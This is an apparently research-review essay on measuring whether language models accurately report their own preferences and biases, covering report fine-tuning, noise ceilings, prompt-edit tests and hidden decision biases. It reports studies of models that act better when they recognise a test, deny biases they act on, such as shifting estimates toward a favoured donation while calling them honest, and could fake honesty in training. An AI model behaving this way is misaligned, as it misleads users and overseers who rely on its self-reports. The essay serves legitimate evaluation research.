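A reader of *Les Misérables* might guess that Valjean would look at the price of a cereal before anything else. A language model could make the same guess both when it chooses for him and when it describes the choice. It could then report its own weights correctly just by considering what Valjean would want, without using any knowledge of how it decides.

In the first experiment, the weights were random, so models couldn't guess them from common sense, and the original models' near-zero scores confirmed this. The third experiment doesn't rule out guessing, because the native weights are not random and the published results compare each model only with its own earlier version. As with the untuned Qwen3 models, common sense may be enough for a fairly accurate report.

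Plunkett and colleagues could have used their existing data to grade GPT-4o's reports against GPT-4o-mini's native weights, and GPT-4o-mini's reports against GPT-4o's. If each model described the other as well as it described itself, the reports would reflect a shared idea of what the characters want. *Training models to predict and explain their in the wild* (2026) ran a related check in a different setting and found evidence against privileged access. A Llama model trained on records of a Qwen model's behavior predicted that behavior as well as the Qwen model did.

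Common sense alone does not explain why the reports improved, though, because the models had as much information about Valjean before report training as after it. If that information was enough for an accurate report, something must have kept the models from using it before the training.

The experiment itself may have made the models worse at describing ordinary tastes. Before anyone asked about Valjean, the models had trained on 5,000 choices by characters with arbitrary tastes, including some who disliked things most people want. This training may have biased their reports toward arbitrary tastes. That could explain why the native reports started out slightly less accurate than the planted ones (.46 against .54 for GPT-4o, and .40 against .50 for GPT-4o-mini), even though common sense should have helped only with the native ones.

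If preference training had made the models' reports less accurate, report training would partly have restored that lost accuracy. The comparison starts with models that had already been through preference training, so it doesn't show how well the original GPT-4o could describe its choices for the new characters. If the original model's reports had correlated with its choices at about .70, report training would only have returned the models to GPT-4o's original accuracy.

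### Learning to use the scale

Report training also taught the models how to answer the question as intended. They were asked how "heavily" they weighted each attribute, which a model could reasonably read as a question about importance. Suppose a model's choices for Jason Bourne imply weights of 80 for suction, −60 for noise, 30 for dirt capacity, 40 for hose reach and 50 for filtration. A model with accurate information about these weights would still give noise a weight of +60 if it reported importance. That sign change alone would reduce the correlation between reported and implied weights for these five attributes from 1 to .13.

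A few examples of correct reports would teach the model to give unwanted attributes negative numbers. Its score would rise sharply, even though it had learned nothing new about its preferences.

Using the numbers inconsistently would have a similar effect, because Plunkett and colleagues calculated their correlations across all characters together. If a model reported Valjean's preferences on a scale of 10 and Bourne's on a scale of 100, the correlation would be lower even if the proportions were right for both. Examples that consistently used the full scale could fix this too.

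The models can't have misunderstood the scale completely, because their first reports on the planted preferences already correlated with their choices at about .5. Nobody knows how much of the later gain came from better use of the numbers. One test would be to train a model to turn written descriptions into weights, using descriptions such as a buyer who hates noise and cares a little about price. This would teach the scale without any examples of the model's own preferences. If reports on native preferences then improved just as much, the gain would have little to do with self-knowledge. Grading the direction and strength of each reported preference separately would also help.

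The source of the gain hardly matters to someone who only wants accurate numbers about shopping decisions, but it strongly affects whether the gain would transfer to other dispositions. Learning what −60 means would not help a model recognize that it gives in to unfounded objections.

### Were the native weights still native?

Plunkett and colleagues measured the native weights in models that had already learned the 100 planted sets of preferences. They call these weights native because no training example concerned the new characters. But fine-tuning can change behavior it didn't target. For example, training GPT-4o to prefer risk also changed how it described other people. Training on one character's dislike of quiet condos might similarly change which hotels a model chooses for another character. Comparing the original GPT-4o's choices for the new characters with the fine-tuned model's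 would show how much had changed.

Report training could have shifted the models' choices again. In the description of the third experiment, the researchers compare reports from before and after report training with one set of native weights, estimated from the preference-trained models. The statistical appendix refers more generally to weights estimated both before and after report training. The paper describes the native weights as unchanged by fine-tuning, but it isn't clear whether the researchers remeasured them to check. If they didn't, the later reports may describe how the models chose before report training.

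### Beyond shopping

Plunkett and colleagues call the second round of fine-tuning "introspection training" because the prompt asks the model to introspect, but they take no position on whether it does. They acknowledge that choosing between goods and services is artificial and not the most important kind of decision language models make. The benefit extended to new characters, but they doubt that it extends very far, and they tested only reports about trade-offs between attributes. They also warn that the method would not work on a model that was already deceptive and aware enough of its situation to fake honesty during training.

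They have since run similar experiments without characters, instructing the model how to make its own choices. They report similar results but give no figures. So the ability to report planted preferences does not seem to depend on playing a role. It is less clear whether reports about native preferences also improve without characters.

That matters because a model has no obvious reason to misdescribe Valjean's taste in cereal. Its beliefs about Valjean guide its choices for him, so if it reports those beliefs honestly, it will probably be about right. Its beliefs about itself may have much less to do with its behavior. A model can describe itself as firm under pressure because good assistants are supposed to be, and still back down whenever a user objects. Training it to state its beliefs more precisely would not make that description accurate.

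Plunkett and colleagues compare their trained models with people, whose reports reached a correlation of about .80 in the best human study, by Morris and colleagues. The fairest comparison is with the models' correlations of .71 and .70 on native preferences, because the people were also describing preferences that no experimenter had given them. Even these figures are not directly comparable, because Morris and colleagues averaged each person's correlation, whereas the models' figures come from 500 attributes pooled across 100 characters.

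Before report training, the correlations for both models and both kinds of preference ranged from .40 to .54. Afterward, they were all between .70 and .75. The models may have been close to the limit of what they could report, or the measurement may have set the limit. Weights estimated from a finite number of choices always contain some error, so even perfectly accurate reports would not correlate perfectly with them.

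## How can a native disposition be measured well enough to check a report?

Plunkett and colleagues had to use regression on a model's later choices to estimate even the preferences they had planted, but they could check the estimates against the weights they had intended. A large mismatch would have meant that either the training or the measurement had failed.

A native disposition comes with no ready-made check on a model's self-report. To find out whether a model gives in too easily to objections, a researcher has to decide which questions to ask, how firmly to object, what counts as giving in, and how many trials are enough. Other reasonable decisions might lead to a different answer. If the measurement is wrong, an accurate self-report will look like a mistake.

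Depending on the disposition, researchers count how often a behavior occurs in different situations, edit prompts to find out what the behavior depends on, or infer preferences from choices.

### Rates across conditions

Blandfort and Pawar split each behavior into conditions and measure its rate in each one. Their test of giving in uses MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. After the model answers a question, the user insists that another option is correct. The rate for a subject is the share of initially correct answers that the model abandons, based on 20 questions.

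A self-report in this setup is a list of predicted rates, one per subject. The correlation between predicted and measured rates shows how well the model predicts on which subjects it is more likely to give in. Because a correlation ignores whether the predictions are too high or too low overall, the researchers also calculate the average gap between the two sets of rates.

Some behaviors are easier to score than others. In one test, the model plays an airline's customer service agent, and the user keeps demanding something the airline's policy forbids. A program can detect with certainty whether the model makes a forbidden change to the reservation database. Open-ended answers usually need a second model as a grader, and the grader's mistakes become part of the ground truth.

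Other scores depend on more than the model's behavior. Exam accuracy, for example, also depends on which answers are correct. A model may predict every answer it would give and still mispredict its accuracy because it lacks knowledge of the subject.

### The noise ceiling

A measured rate depends partly on chance. A model that gives in half the time might do so in 7 of 10 trials, or in only 3. Because of this sampling noise, even a perfect predictor could reach only a limited correlation with the measured rates, and that limit is called the noise ceiling.

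Let $p_i$ be the true rate in condition $i$, meaning the rate that unlimited trials would give, and let $y_i = p_i + e_i$ be the measured rate. Write $V$ for the variance of the true rates across conditions and $N$ for the average variance of the sampling error $e_i$. The errors average zero in every condition, so they are uncorrelated with the true rates. The measured rates then have variance $V + N$, and their covariance with the true rates is $V$. A perfect predictor reports the true rates, so its correlation with the measured ones is

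$$r_{\max} = \frac{V}{\sqrt{V\,(V+N)}} = \sqrt{\frac{V}{V+N}}$$

*Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) derives the same ceiling for programs that predict human ratings, such as ratings of sound quality. Neuroscientists use it too, and *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses* gives a version for brain scans.

With $n$ independent trials, a measured rate has a sampling variance of $p(1-p)/n$. If the true rates average $m$, the mean sampling variance across conditions is

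$$N = \frac{m(1-m) - V}{n}$$

Suppose a model's true rates average 50% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so $V = 0.01$. Ten samples per condition give $N = 0.24/10 = 0.024$ and a ceiling of $\sqrt{0.01/0.034} \approx .54$. A hundred samples give $N = 0.0024$ and a ceiling of about .90. The table includes two other cases.

| Samples per condition | Average 50%, standard deviation 10 points | Average 50%, standard deviation 30 points | Average 2%, standard deviation 1 point |
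|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | .54 | .92 | .22 |
| 100 | .90 | .99 | .58 |
| 1,000 | .99 | 1.00 | .91 |

If a model's behavior differs greatly between conditions, ten samples are enough to show the difference. Rare behaviors take far more samples to measure, and they include many of the behaviors that matter most for safety.

A self-report's score is hard to interpret without the ceiling. A correlation of .45 would be close to the best possible result if the ceiling were .54, but only half of what is possible if it were .90. Duan (2026) notes in *What Will Post-Training Fix?* that a weak predictor and an unpredictable target can both produce a low score. Duan tried to predict which math problems a model would get better at through further training. The usual predictors did poorly, but separate training runs agreed closely enough to give a ceiling of about .9, so the low scores were due to weak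 predictors.

Researchers never see the true rates, so they have to estimate the ceiling. Cumlin's method subtracts the estimated sampling variance from the variance of the measured rates to estimate $V$. Another method is to measure each rate twice, independently. The two sets of measurements have only the true rates in common, so the correlation between them is $V/(V+N)$, the square of the ceiling.

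Researchers can also use a single set of trials by splitting it in half at random. Each half is noisier than the full set, so the Spearman–Brown formula converts the correlation between the halves, $r$, into $2r/(1+r)$ for the full set. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) uses this method to study how irrelevant text in a prompt changes models' accuracy on individual questions, comparing 20 trials with the text to 20 without it. On one difficult exam, the halves correlated at .50 on average, which the formula corrects to .67, giving a ceiling of about .82.

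Blandfort and Pawar simulate repeated measurements from the rates they observed. They drop any combination of model and test with a ceiling below about .71, the point at which sampling noise is as large as the true variation. In the example with a standard deviation of 10 points, reaching that ceiling takes 24 samples per condition.

*Language Models' Self-Reports* tested 12 models on nine behaviors, counting the same model with and without reasoning as two. Of the 108 combinations of model and behavior, six were too noisy to use and another nine had no variation because the behavior never occurred. For instance, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 took no harmful action in 20 runs of each of 24 scenarios about blackmail, leaking secrets and letting someone die.

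A correlation cannot be used to grade a self-report in such a case. The 480 runs without blackmail show that a model's average rate in these scenarios is probably below 1%, which fits a report of "I would never do that." They are much weaker evidence about any single scenario, because a model with a 10% chance of blackmail in one of them would still complete 20 runs without it about 12% of the time.

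Having too few conditions is a separate problem that the ceiling does not cover. Cumlin recommends at least 50 items for a correlation of this kind, but the final tests in Blandfort and Pawar's study have between 7 and 33 conditions. With seven conditions, a report unrelated to the model's behavior would still produce a correlation above .75 or below −.75 about one time in twenty. Blandfort and Pawar therefore base their conclusions on averages over many models and tests.

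### Editing the prompt

A rate shows how often a model does something, but many self-reports are about why it does it. A model might state, for example, that an applicant's name had no effect on its hiring advice. A researcher can check this with a counterfactual edit, changing only the name and seeing whether the advice changes.

Such tests are simple when the researcher already suspects a particular influence. It is harder to find influences that nobody has thought of. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, automated the search with a system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), which works in four steps:

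1. **Sample.** The model under study answers several thousand prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots. It answers each prompt 30 times.
2. **Screen.** Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and looks for unexpected behavior that occurs in at least 30% of them. It writes a yes-or-no question that identifies the behavior in a single answer, and this question stays the same from then on.
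3. **Investigate.** An agent running on Opus tries to find the cause by editing the prompt, usually 10 to 15 times. After each edit the model under study gives 30 new answers, and a separate model applies the yes-or-no question to each one.
4. **Verify.** A judge model scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. The researchers keep investigations that average at least 8 out of 10.

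One investigation concerned Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google. A user asked it to explain an animation script containing a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. The function multiplies a random fraction by its first number, rounds down, and adds the second, so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers.

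When the agent renamed the two parameters from `max` and `min` to `a` and `b`, the error appeared in 1 of 30 answers. The names `upper` and `lower` also led to the error, while `multiplier` and `offset` did not. Gemma had apparently relied on the names' meanings instead of working through the arithmetic.

Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured effects of the edits as ground truth, not explanations like this one, because many explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. They turn each edit into a claim that it would change the rate of the behavior by at least 30 percentage points. They label the claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they leave out claims that fall in between. Renaming the parameters changed the rate by 83 points, so the claim about that edit is labeled true.

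The wide gap between the thresholds protects the labels from noise. When two rates are near 50% and each comes from 30 answers, the difference between them has a standard error of about 13 points, so chance could easily produce a change of 15 points but almost certainly not one of 50.

Researchers can then turn a claim into a question for the model, such as "Would your description of the function change if the parameters had other names?" The answer is right or wrong, whatever the full explanation is. Karvonen and colleagues also used such claims to train models. Each investigation costs about $2, so researchers can afford thousands of them.

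However, the thresholds and filters favor behaviors that are easy to explain. Removing the cause of a behavior that occurs 30% of the time cannot lower its rate by 50 points, so less frequent behaviors contribute few true claims. The researchers also used model judges to exclude edits that changed several things at once, effects that did not recur when another agent made the same edit, and behaviors without a concrete cause. For example, a trivial change to the prompt might change the name of a story's heroine from Sarah to Anna for no identifiable reason. Of 4,433 claims about Gemma, 1,294 remained after the researchers filtered them and balanced the numbers of true and false claims. A model could do well on these claims and still be poor at identifying the messier influences on its behavior.

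Most of these investigations also cover a single prompt, but a disposition extends across many. Gemma's mistake about one function does not show that it generally relies on names over arithmetic. Another investigation comes closer to measuring a disposition. A model had replaced a user's data with a sine wave while converting code to MATLAB, a programming language for engineers. The agent found that the model also tended to plot sine waves on other MATLAB prompts, but never on prompts about R or JavaScript.

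### Tools that work on planted behaviors

Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE to test whether methods that succeed on planted behaviors succeed on natural ones. They looked at interpretability tools, which researchers use to study what happens inside a network. In earlier work, such tools had helped auditors find hidden quirks that had been fine-tuned into models.

In the new test, a predictor (Claude Opus 4.8) read a conversation and a claim about an edit, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also consult one of three tools that read the target model's activations. The first, an activation oracle, is a model that answers questions about the activations. The second, a natural-language autoencoder, describes them in ordinary sentences. The third, a sparse autoencoder, breaks them down into many features, each with a short label.

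None of the tools helped the predictor. Karvonen and colleagues measured success by how often the predictor rated a random true claim as more probable than a random false one. For Gemma, access to a tool changed this figure by between −.012 and +.004, depending on the tool and its settings, and every confidence interval included zero. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B, and with predictors from OpenAI and Google. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 optimize the prompts and settings overnight, but this didn't help.

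They think the difference lies in how a planted quirk shows up in the activations. If researchers have fine-tuned a model to keep a particular word secret, that word can be active inside the network when nothing in the conversation mentions it, so an auditor only has to look for something that doesn't belong. With Gemma's mistake, the cause was already in the prompt. The tools usually picked up both the cause and the behavior but rarely connected them. The natural-language autoencoder's output contained an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the claims whose edit changed the behavior.

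This is a warning for research on self-reports, because a method that detects planted tendencies may depend on traces that only fine-tuning leaves. But a model doesn't use these tools to describe itself, so the result doesn't show that self-reports will fail in the same way, or that the information is missing from the network. Better tools might find it, and nobody knows how well any predictor could do without running the edits.

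### Stated and revealed preferences

Economists distinguish the preferences people state from those their choices reveal. For a language model, a stated preference is a self-report, and researchers can check it against the model's choices, though the result depends heavily on how they ask.

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) compared the stated and revealed rankings of 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity, in 24 models. For the stated ranking, they showed each model many pairs of values and asked which it put first. For the revealed ranking, they gave the model 3,000 dilemmas in which it had to choose between two actions that served different values. They then calculated the rank correlation between the two rankings.

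When the models had to pick a side every time, agreement varied widely, and the correlation for Llama-3.1-405B was about .2. The researchers then let models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when stating their values, and left those answers out of the rankings. The stated rankings therefore reflected only comparisons on which a model had a definite view. The dilemmas stayed the same, but Llama's correlation rose to about .7, and agreement increased across models.

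Allowing neutral answers in the dilemmas as well had the opposite effect. The correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because they avoided taking sides so often that little was left to rank. A model that answers "depends" both in the abstract and in practice is consistent but still gets a low score.

The answer options also affected the comparison between stronger and weaker models. When models could give neutral answers only when stating their values, the stated values of more capable models matched their choices more closely (a rank correlation of .58 between capability and agreement across 16 models). There was no sign of this pattern when neutral answers were never allowed (−.20).

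A fair test has to offer the model the same options it will have in the situations its self-report is about, so no single protocol is right for every purpose. Forced choices are a reasonable test of how an agent will act when it must either send an email or not. A chatbot can usually discuss both sides, so forcing it to choose measures something its users may never see.

A low correlation may also come partly from difficulty in applying values to complicated cases, rather than from poor self-knowledge. When Mahajan and colleagues put each model's stated ranking into its instructions and repeated the dilemmas, a few small models followed their rankings a little more closely, but many models, including the Claude models, followed theirs less closely.

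A model's numerical estimates may also be inconsistent with each other. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) asked six models to estimate what a customer with certain tastes would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. Suppose a model estimates that a traveler would pay up to $220 for room A and $250 for room B, and the rooms cost $150 and $200. Room A is then worth $70 more to the traveler than it costs, and room B is worth $50 more, so B would have to be $20 cheaper to be equally attractive. The model should give that same $20 figure when asked to compare the two offers directly.

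Ford and colleagues asked every question 15 times, divided the questions into nine groups per model, and looked for a set of dollar values that would fit a model's average answers. For five of the six models, no set of values fit any of the groups. For the sixth, Qwen 3.6 27B, no set fit four of the nine groups. The remaining error was 2% to 6% of the typical price for flights and apartments, but 19% to 45% for hotels. In 1 to 6 of the 48 comparisons per model, the model clearly favored different offers depending on which of the two ways it was asked.

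A noise ceiling does not reveal this kind of error. Repeating one question more times makes its answer more precise and brings the ceiling closer to 1. But another question about the same preference may have an equally precise answer that contradicts the first. If so, there may be no single number for the model to report.

These judgments were about a customer, and a model's own preferences might be more consistent. But the models Plunkett and colleagues tested also chose on behalf of others, and some of the mismatch between the models' numerical reports and their choices could come from the change in format.

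A choice can reflect beliefs as well as preferences. A model that advises against an operation may think it is likely to fail, or may consider failure especially bad. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues separate the two by asking a model for its probabilities along with its decision, then working out how bad it would have to consider each outcome for the decision to make sense. Without the probabilities, a researcher could mark a model's correct report about its values as wrong because the model had an unusual view of the odds.

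### Do measured preferences matter elsewhere?

Even very consistent choices may predict little about what a model does outside the test. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another. They fitted a ranking to some of the choices, and it predicted the rest with 94% accuracy. They then asked the models to write essays and other texts for a competition, and told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its text won.

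The models did not write better when the prize was something they had ranked highly. Judges who did not know about the prizes preferred those texts 51.2% of the time, no different from chance. The models could have done better, because texts written after a plain instruction to make a strong effort won 76.8% of the time. Zhou and Ackerman report that Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, where models' preferences showed up in their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

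Other results suggest that models' preferences do affect their behavior. In *Value Leakage* (2026), models worked on a task that would lead to a donation, and how long they persisted depended on who would receive the money. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose, so that their choices had consequences. They found stable preferences, such as for technical work over real estate and for well-written prompts. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences.

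These findings are compatible if preferences affect which task a model picks and whether it keeps going, but not how well it writes. So to grade a self-report, researchers have to measure the behavior that the report describes. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) turns questionnaire items into 23,000 realistic requests for advice, to get closer to everyday use. Across 25 models, self-reported values predicted the advice poorly. But someone who values caution may reasonably advise a friend to take a risk, so this is not clear evidence that the models misdescribed their values.

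### What can spoil the measurement

Small changes in a prompt can alter a model's behavior. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) cites evidence that models' personality scores change with paraphrasing, the order of the questions and the earlier conversation. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found that most models split money equally in simple allocation games. When the researchers disguised the social nature of the game, the models' choices shifted toward maximizing the payoff.

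A model's measured dispositions can also depend on what it is being used for. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) ranked nine models on 11 traits in five deployment contexts. Every model's rank changed with the context on at least one trait. About a fifth of the variation in scores came from context affecting some models differently from others, so a ranking from one context may be wrong in another.

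Taking more samples doesn't solve this problem, but using more wordings does. Let $W$ be the variance that the choice of wording adds to a condition's rate. With $k$ wordings, the ceiling for a report about the model's general tendency becomes

$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{V}{V + W/k + N}}$$

Suppose that, in the earlier example, wording also shifts the rates with a standard deviation of 10 points, so that $W = V = 0.01$. A hundred samples of a single wording then give a ceiling of about .67, while a hundred spread over five wordings give about .84. *Value Leakage* partly follows this approach by asking models to rate activities in four wordings.

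Personas are a more extreme case, because a model can play characters with radically different preferences. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* looked for a mechanism common to these personas by training simple classifiers to predict a model's choices from its activations. In Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, it found a direction in the activations that tracks what the model prefers as its situation changes. A model could therefore describe its current preferences correctly and still be wrong about its preferences under another persona, so researchers should ask for the self-report under the same instructions they use when measuring the behavior.

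Models may also recognize that they are in a test and behave better than usual. Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that they cannot rule this out, and that it could explain why the strongest models never misbehaved in some of their tests. A report of "I would never do that" would then match the measurements but be false about ordinary use. And if a model accurately reported how it behaves with real users, a researcher who had seen only its test behavior would mark the report wrong.

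A measurement can also go out of date, since companies update the models behind their services. Blandfort and Pawar collected their data between June and August 2026 and published the measured rates, because someone who repeats the tests later may be testing a different model. The safest approach is to collect the self-report and the behavior from the same version at about the same time.

Finally, *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* suggests that there may be no stable disposition to measure. A researcher can check this before asking for any self-report by measuring the tendency separately with each half of the wordings and comparing the results. If the results disagree, the model could still correctly report that its behavior depends on the wording. A researcher could test that report by asking the model which wordings would make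 it give in.

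## Do models report the native tendencies and biases that sway their decisions?

Suppose a model that screens loan applications approves women slightly more often than men with the same finances. It could fail to report this in three ways. It might leave gender out when explaining a decision, but acknowledge the influence if asked. It might deny the influence when asked, despite having information that contradicts the denial. Or it might have no information about the influence that it can use in an answer, so even an honest reply would be a guess.

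A user can get around an omission by asking a better question. Asking doesn't help if the model lacks the information, and a false denial can look much like a lack of information to the user. Most experiments on native biases detect only omissions. Comparing a model's questionnaire answers with its behavior can show that a report is wrong, but usually not why.

### Biases missing from the reasoning

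*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin and colleagues, 2023) showed that hints in a prompt could change models' answers without appearing in their explanations. Recent models often ignore such hints, as *Value Leakage* notes, so this test is dated. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) instead automated the search for influences that nobody planted. It looked for factors that change a model's decisions but rarely appear as reasons in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. The paper uses "bias" for any such systematic effect, fair or unfair.

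The search starts with a set of cases, such as 2,500 loan applications. A language model reads 30 varied examples and proposes factors that might matter, without seeing any decisions. It also writes instructions for adding each factor to a case and removing it. These edits produce two versions of every application that should differ only in that factor, such as the applicant's religion. A judge model discards factors whose edits also change something else, which eliminated 42% of the candidates.

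The model under study then decides both versions of each case. Pairs with the same decision are no evidence of an effect, so the test uses only the pairs in which the decision flipped. If the factor makes no difference, flips should be about equally common in both directions. Let $b$ be the number of pairs in which only the version with the factor succeeds, $c$ the number in which only the other version does, and $n$ the number of all pairs. McNemar's test uses the first of these quantities, and the second is the size of the effect:

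$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} \qquad\qquad \Delta = \frac{b-c}{n}$$

The more factors the researchers test, the stronger the evidence they require for each one. Finally, another model reads the reasoning behind the flipped decisions. If more than 30% of these decisions cite the factor as a reason, the researchers drop it from their list.

They tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. The table shows the effects that passed every step.

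| Decision | Factor that helped the applicant | Models affected | Effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Being a woman | 5 | 2.8–5.1 |
| Hiring | Being Black or having a Black-sounding name | 5 | 2.7–5.1 |
| Hiring | Speaking Spanish | 1 | 4.0 |
| Loans | Being a woman | 5 | 1.5–2.8 |
| Loans | Good English | 3 | 2.1–4.8 |
| Loans | Formal writing | 2 | 3.3–4.4 |
| Loans | Belonging to an ethnic minority | 2 | 2.0–6.0 |
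| Loans | Belonging to a minority religion | 1 | 3.7 |
| Admissions | Being a woman | 3 | 2.6–6.0 |
| Admissions | Belonging to an ethnic minority | 4 | 2.6–5.8 |

Every gender effect favored women, and every racial or ethnic effect favored the minority group. According to Arcuschin and colleagues, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had already found the hiring biases by hand in the same résumés, with effects of 6 to 12 points. Karvonen and Marks also found that reasoning before answering reduces such biases, which may be why the newer figures are smaller. The Spanish effect was new, and the job description included no language requirement.

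Claude Sonnet 4 showed the religious effect. In one pair of applications that differed only in a sentence about religious affiliation, the model treated the applicant's debts as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. The model cited religion in its reasoning for 12.4% of all the flipped decisions.

Not all of the other 87.6% are failures to report, because some decisions flip by chance. The published *p*-value implies roughly 350 flips, with about 93 more in favor of the minority religion than against it. Religion may therefore have changed as few as 93 decisions, and the model was right not to cite it in the others. But the reasoning cited religion in only about 44 of the 350 flips. Even if religion changed all 44, the model would still have failed to cite it in about half of the 93 decisions that religion changed.

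To test the method, the researchers instructed Gemma-3-27B to favor or penalize certain applicants, either secretly or openly. The method found 34 of the 40 secret biases and correctly excluded all 40 open ones. It can still miss biases that the proposing model doesn't suggest, and an edit can have a hidden confound, for example if women's names are more common in the résumés for some kinds of work.

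Grok 4.1 Fast brought up demographic factors far more often than the other models. It mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of its responses to the unedited cases, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In admissions, Grok sometimes cited an applicant's background as a point in their favor. In loan decisions, it dismissed demographics as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting."

The method counts that dismissal as a mention. If demographics did affect Grok's loan decisions, the dismissal was a false denial, but the method would treat it the same as an open admission. It therefore detects only omissions, so a model can pass without being honest.

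The researchers also did not ask the models about their tendencies. With an effect of 3 points, a model that says "gender made no difference" is right about nearly every single decision, even though it would be wrong to say "I treat men and women alike." Someone checking for a disposition would have to ask how the model treats men and women in general.

### Denials

*Value Leakage* separates denials from omissions. In one task, a user asks for an estimate, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentions a bet. If the estimate is above a threshold, a good cause will receive a donation, and otherwise a bad cause will. Other prompts reverse the condition. The threshold is the model's median estimate without a bet, so a model that ignored the bet would help the good cause about half the time.

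Suppose a fraction $p$ of a model's answers are biased and always help the good cause, while the rest do so half of the time. The share of answers that help the good cause is then

$$s = p + \frac{1-p}{2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 2s - 1$$

Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a $p$ of about .8, meaning roughly 90% of their estimates helped the good cause. For GPT-5.6, $p$ was only .16.

This gives a minimum number of false denials, though it doesn't identify which answers were biased. Suppose 90 of 100 answers help the good cause, so that 80 must be biased. In those 90 answers, the model admits the influence in 10, mentions a possible bias in 20, doesn't address it in 20, and states that the estimate is unbiased in 40. Even if all 50 answers without a denial were biased, they would account for only 50 of the 80, so at least 30 of the denials must be false.

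By this method, the researchers attributed a large share of the Claude models' bias to answers in which the models denied it. Qwen3.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often wrote openly that they were aiming for the good cause. In one case, an estimate below 40 million would help the good cause. In its reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 moved from 54 million spots to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, while describing its estimates as honest. For closed models, the researchers mostly had only summaries of the reasoning. But when they examined Opus 4.8's full reasoning, they found that the model acknowledged the influence even less often there than in the summaries.

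In the giraffe example, the model had the information, because it had written out the revisions itself. The researchers conclude that such a model either fails to notice what it is doing or notices and is dishonest, and the experiment can't show which. The models also volunteered these statements rather than making them in answer to a direct question about the bet.

Models can also disclose a bias only partially. In another task, a user weighing a job offer asked for research on whether interesting work matters. Claude Fable 5 cited a paper on making a dull job more interesting in 50% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, its developer, and in 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. It mentioned a possible conflict of interest in 58% of its reasoning summaries in the first situation and 5% in the second. Most other models mentioned one less than 1% of the time. Such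 a warning is useful, but a user can't learn from it that the selection of papers has changed.

Models can also seem unbiased when a question makes the issue obvious. In *Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models Still Form Biased Associations* (2025), Bai and colleagues adapted the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use to look for associations that people may not admit to or be aware of. Arcuschin and colleagues summarize the results as showing widespread stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. Slama and colleagues note that these associations predicted discriminatory decisions, but that measuring both in one session may let the first task influence the second. A person can sincerely reject a stereotype and still make the association, so a mismatch between a model's explicit answers and its associations does not prove that it was concealing anything.

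### Naming the factor that decided a choice

Models have less obvious reason to hide how they choose between two software packages. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) had models choose between two drugs, policies or software packages, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. For drugs, these were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. The model had to name its choice and the most important attribute together, as in "A. Safety."

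Like Plunkett and colleagues, Freedman and Toni used logistic regression to estimate how much weight each attribute carried. They fitted it to 400 problems and applied it to 100 new ones. The regression predicted 80.4% of the new choices, averaged over four model families with and without extended reasoning. In 61.0% of cases, the language model named the attribute that contributed most to the predicted choice.

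That 61% is hard to interpret. When the regression predicts the wrong option, the attribute it identifies favors the option the model rejected, so the model's answer almost never matches. Among correctly predicted choices, the match is about 76%. But each option is better than the other on only one to three attributes, so assuming the researchers drew the ratings evenly, a model that picked at random among the attributes favoring its choice would match at least 59% of the time. The reports do contain information about the models' decisions, but much less than a comparison with one-in-four guessing would suggest.

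Many of the mismatches occurred where the two leading attributes had nearly equal influence. In those cases, the attribute the model named differed from the one the regression identified 42% of the time, compared with 11% where one attribute was clearly ahead. Still, some reports named an attribute that mattered less to the choice than the one the regression identified. In 314 mismatches, the researchers deleted one attribute at a time from the problem. Deleting the regression's attribute changed the choice in 59% of cases, while deleting the model's changed it in 36%.

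This kind of direct question can show that a model's answer is wrong, but not whether the model had the information to give a better one. In a new conversation, the researchers asked the same model to rate how decisive each attribute was, without making a choice. Its top-rated attribute matched the regression 61.3% of the time, so having just made the choice apparently gave a model little extra information about its reasons.

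The most favorable evidence comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, who graded explanations by whether they help someone predict the model. For example, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, sees that answer and guesses what the first model will decide about another real patient who differs in at most two respects. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. If $A_0$ and $A_1$ are its accuracies without and with the explanation, the score is

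$$\frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

An improvement from 80% to 86% correct, for instance, scores 30%, because the explanation removed 6 of the 20 percentage points of error.

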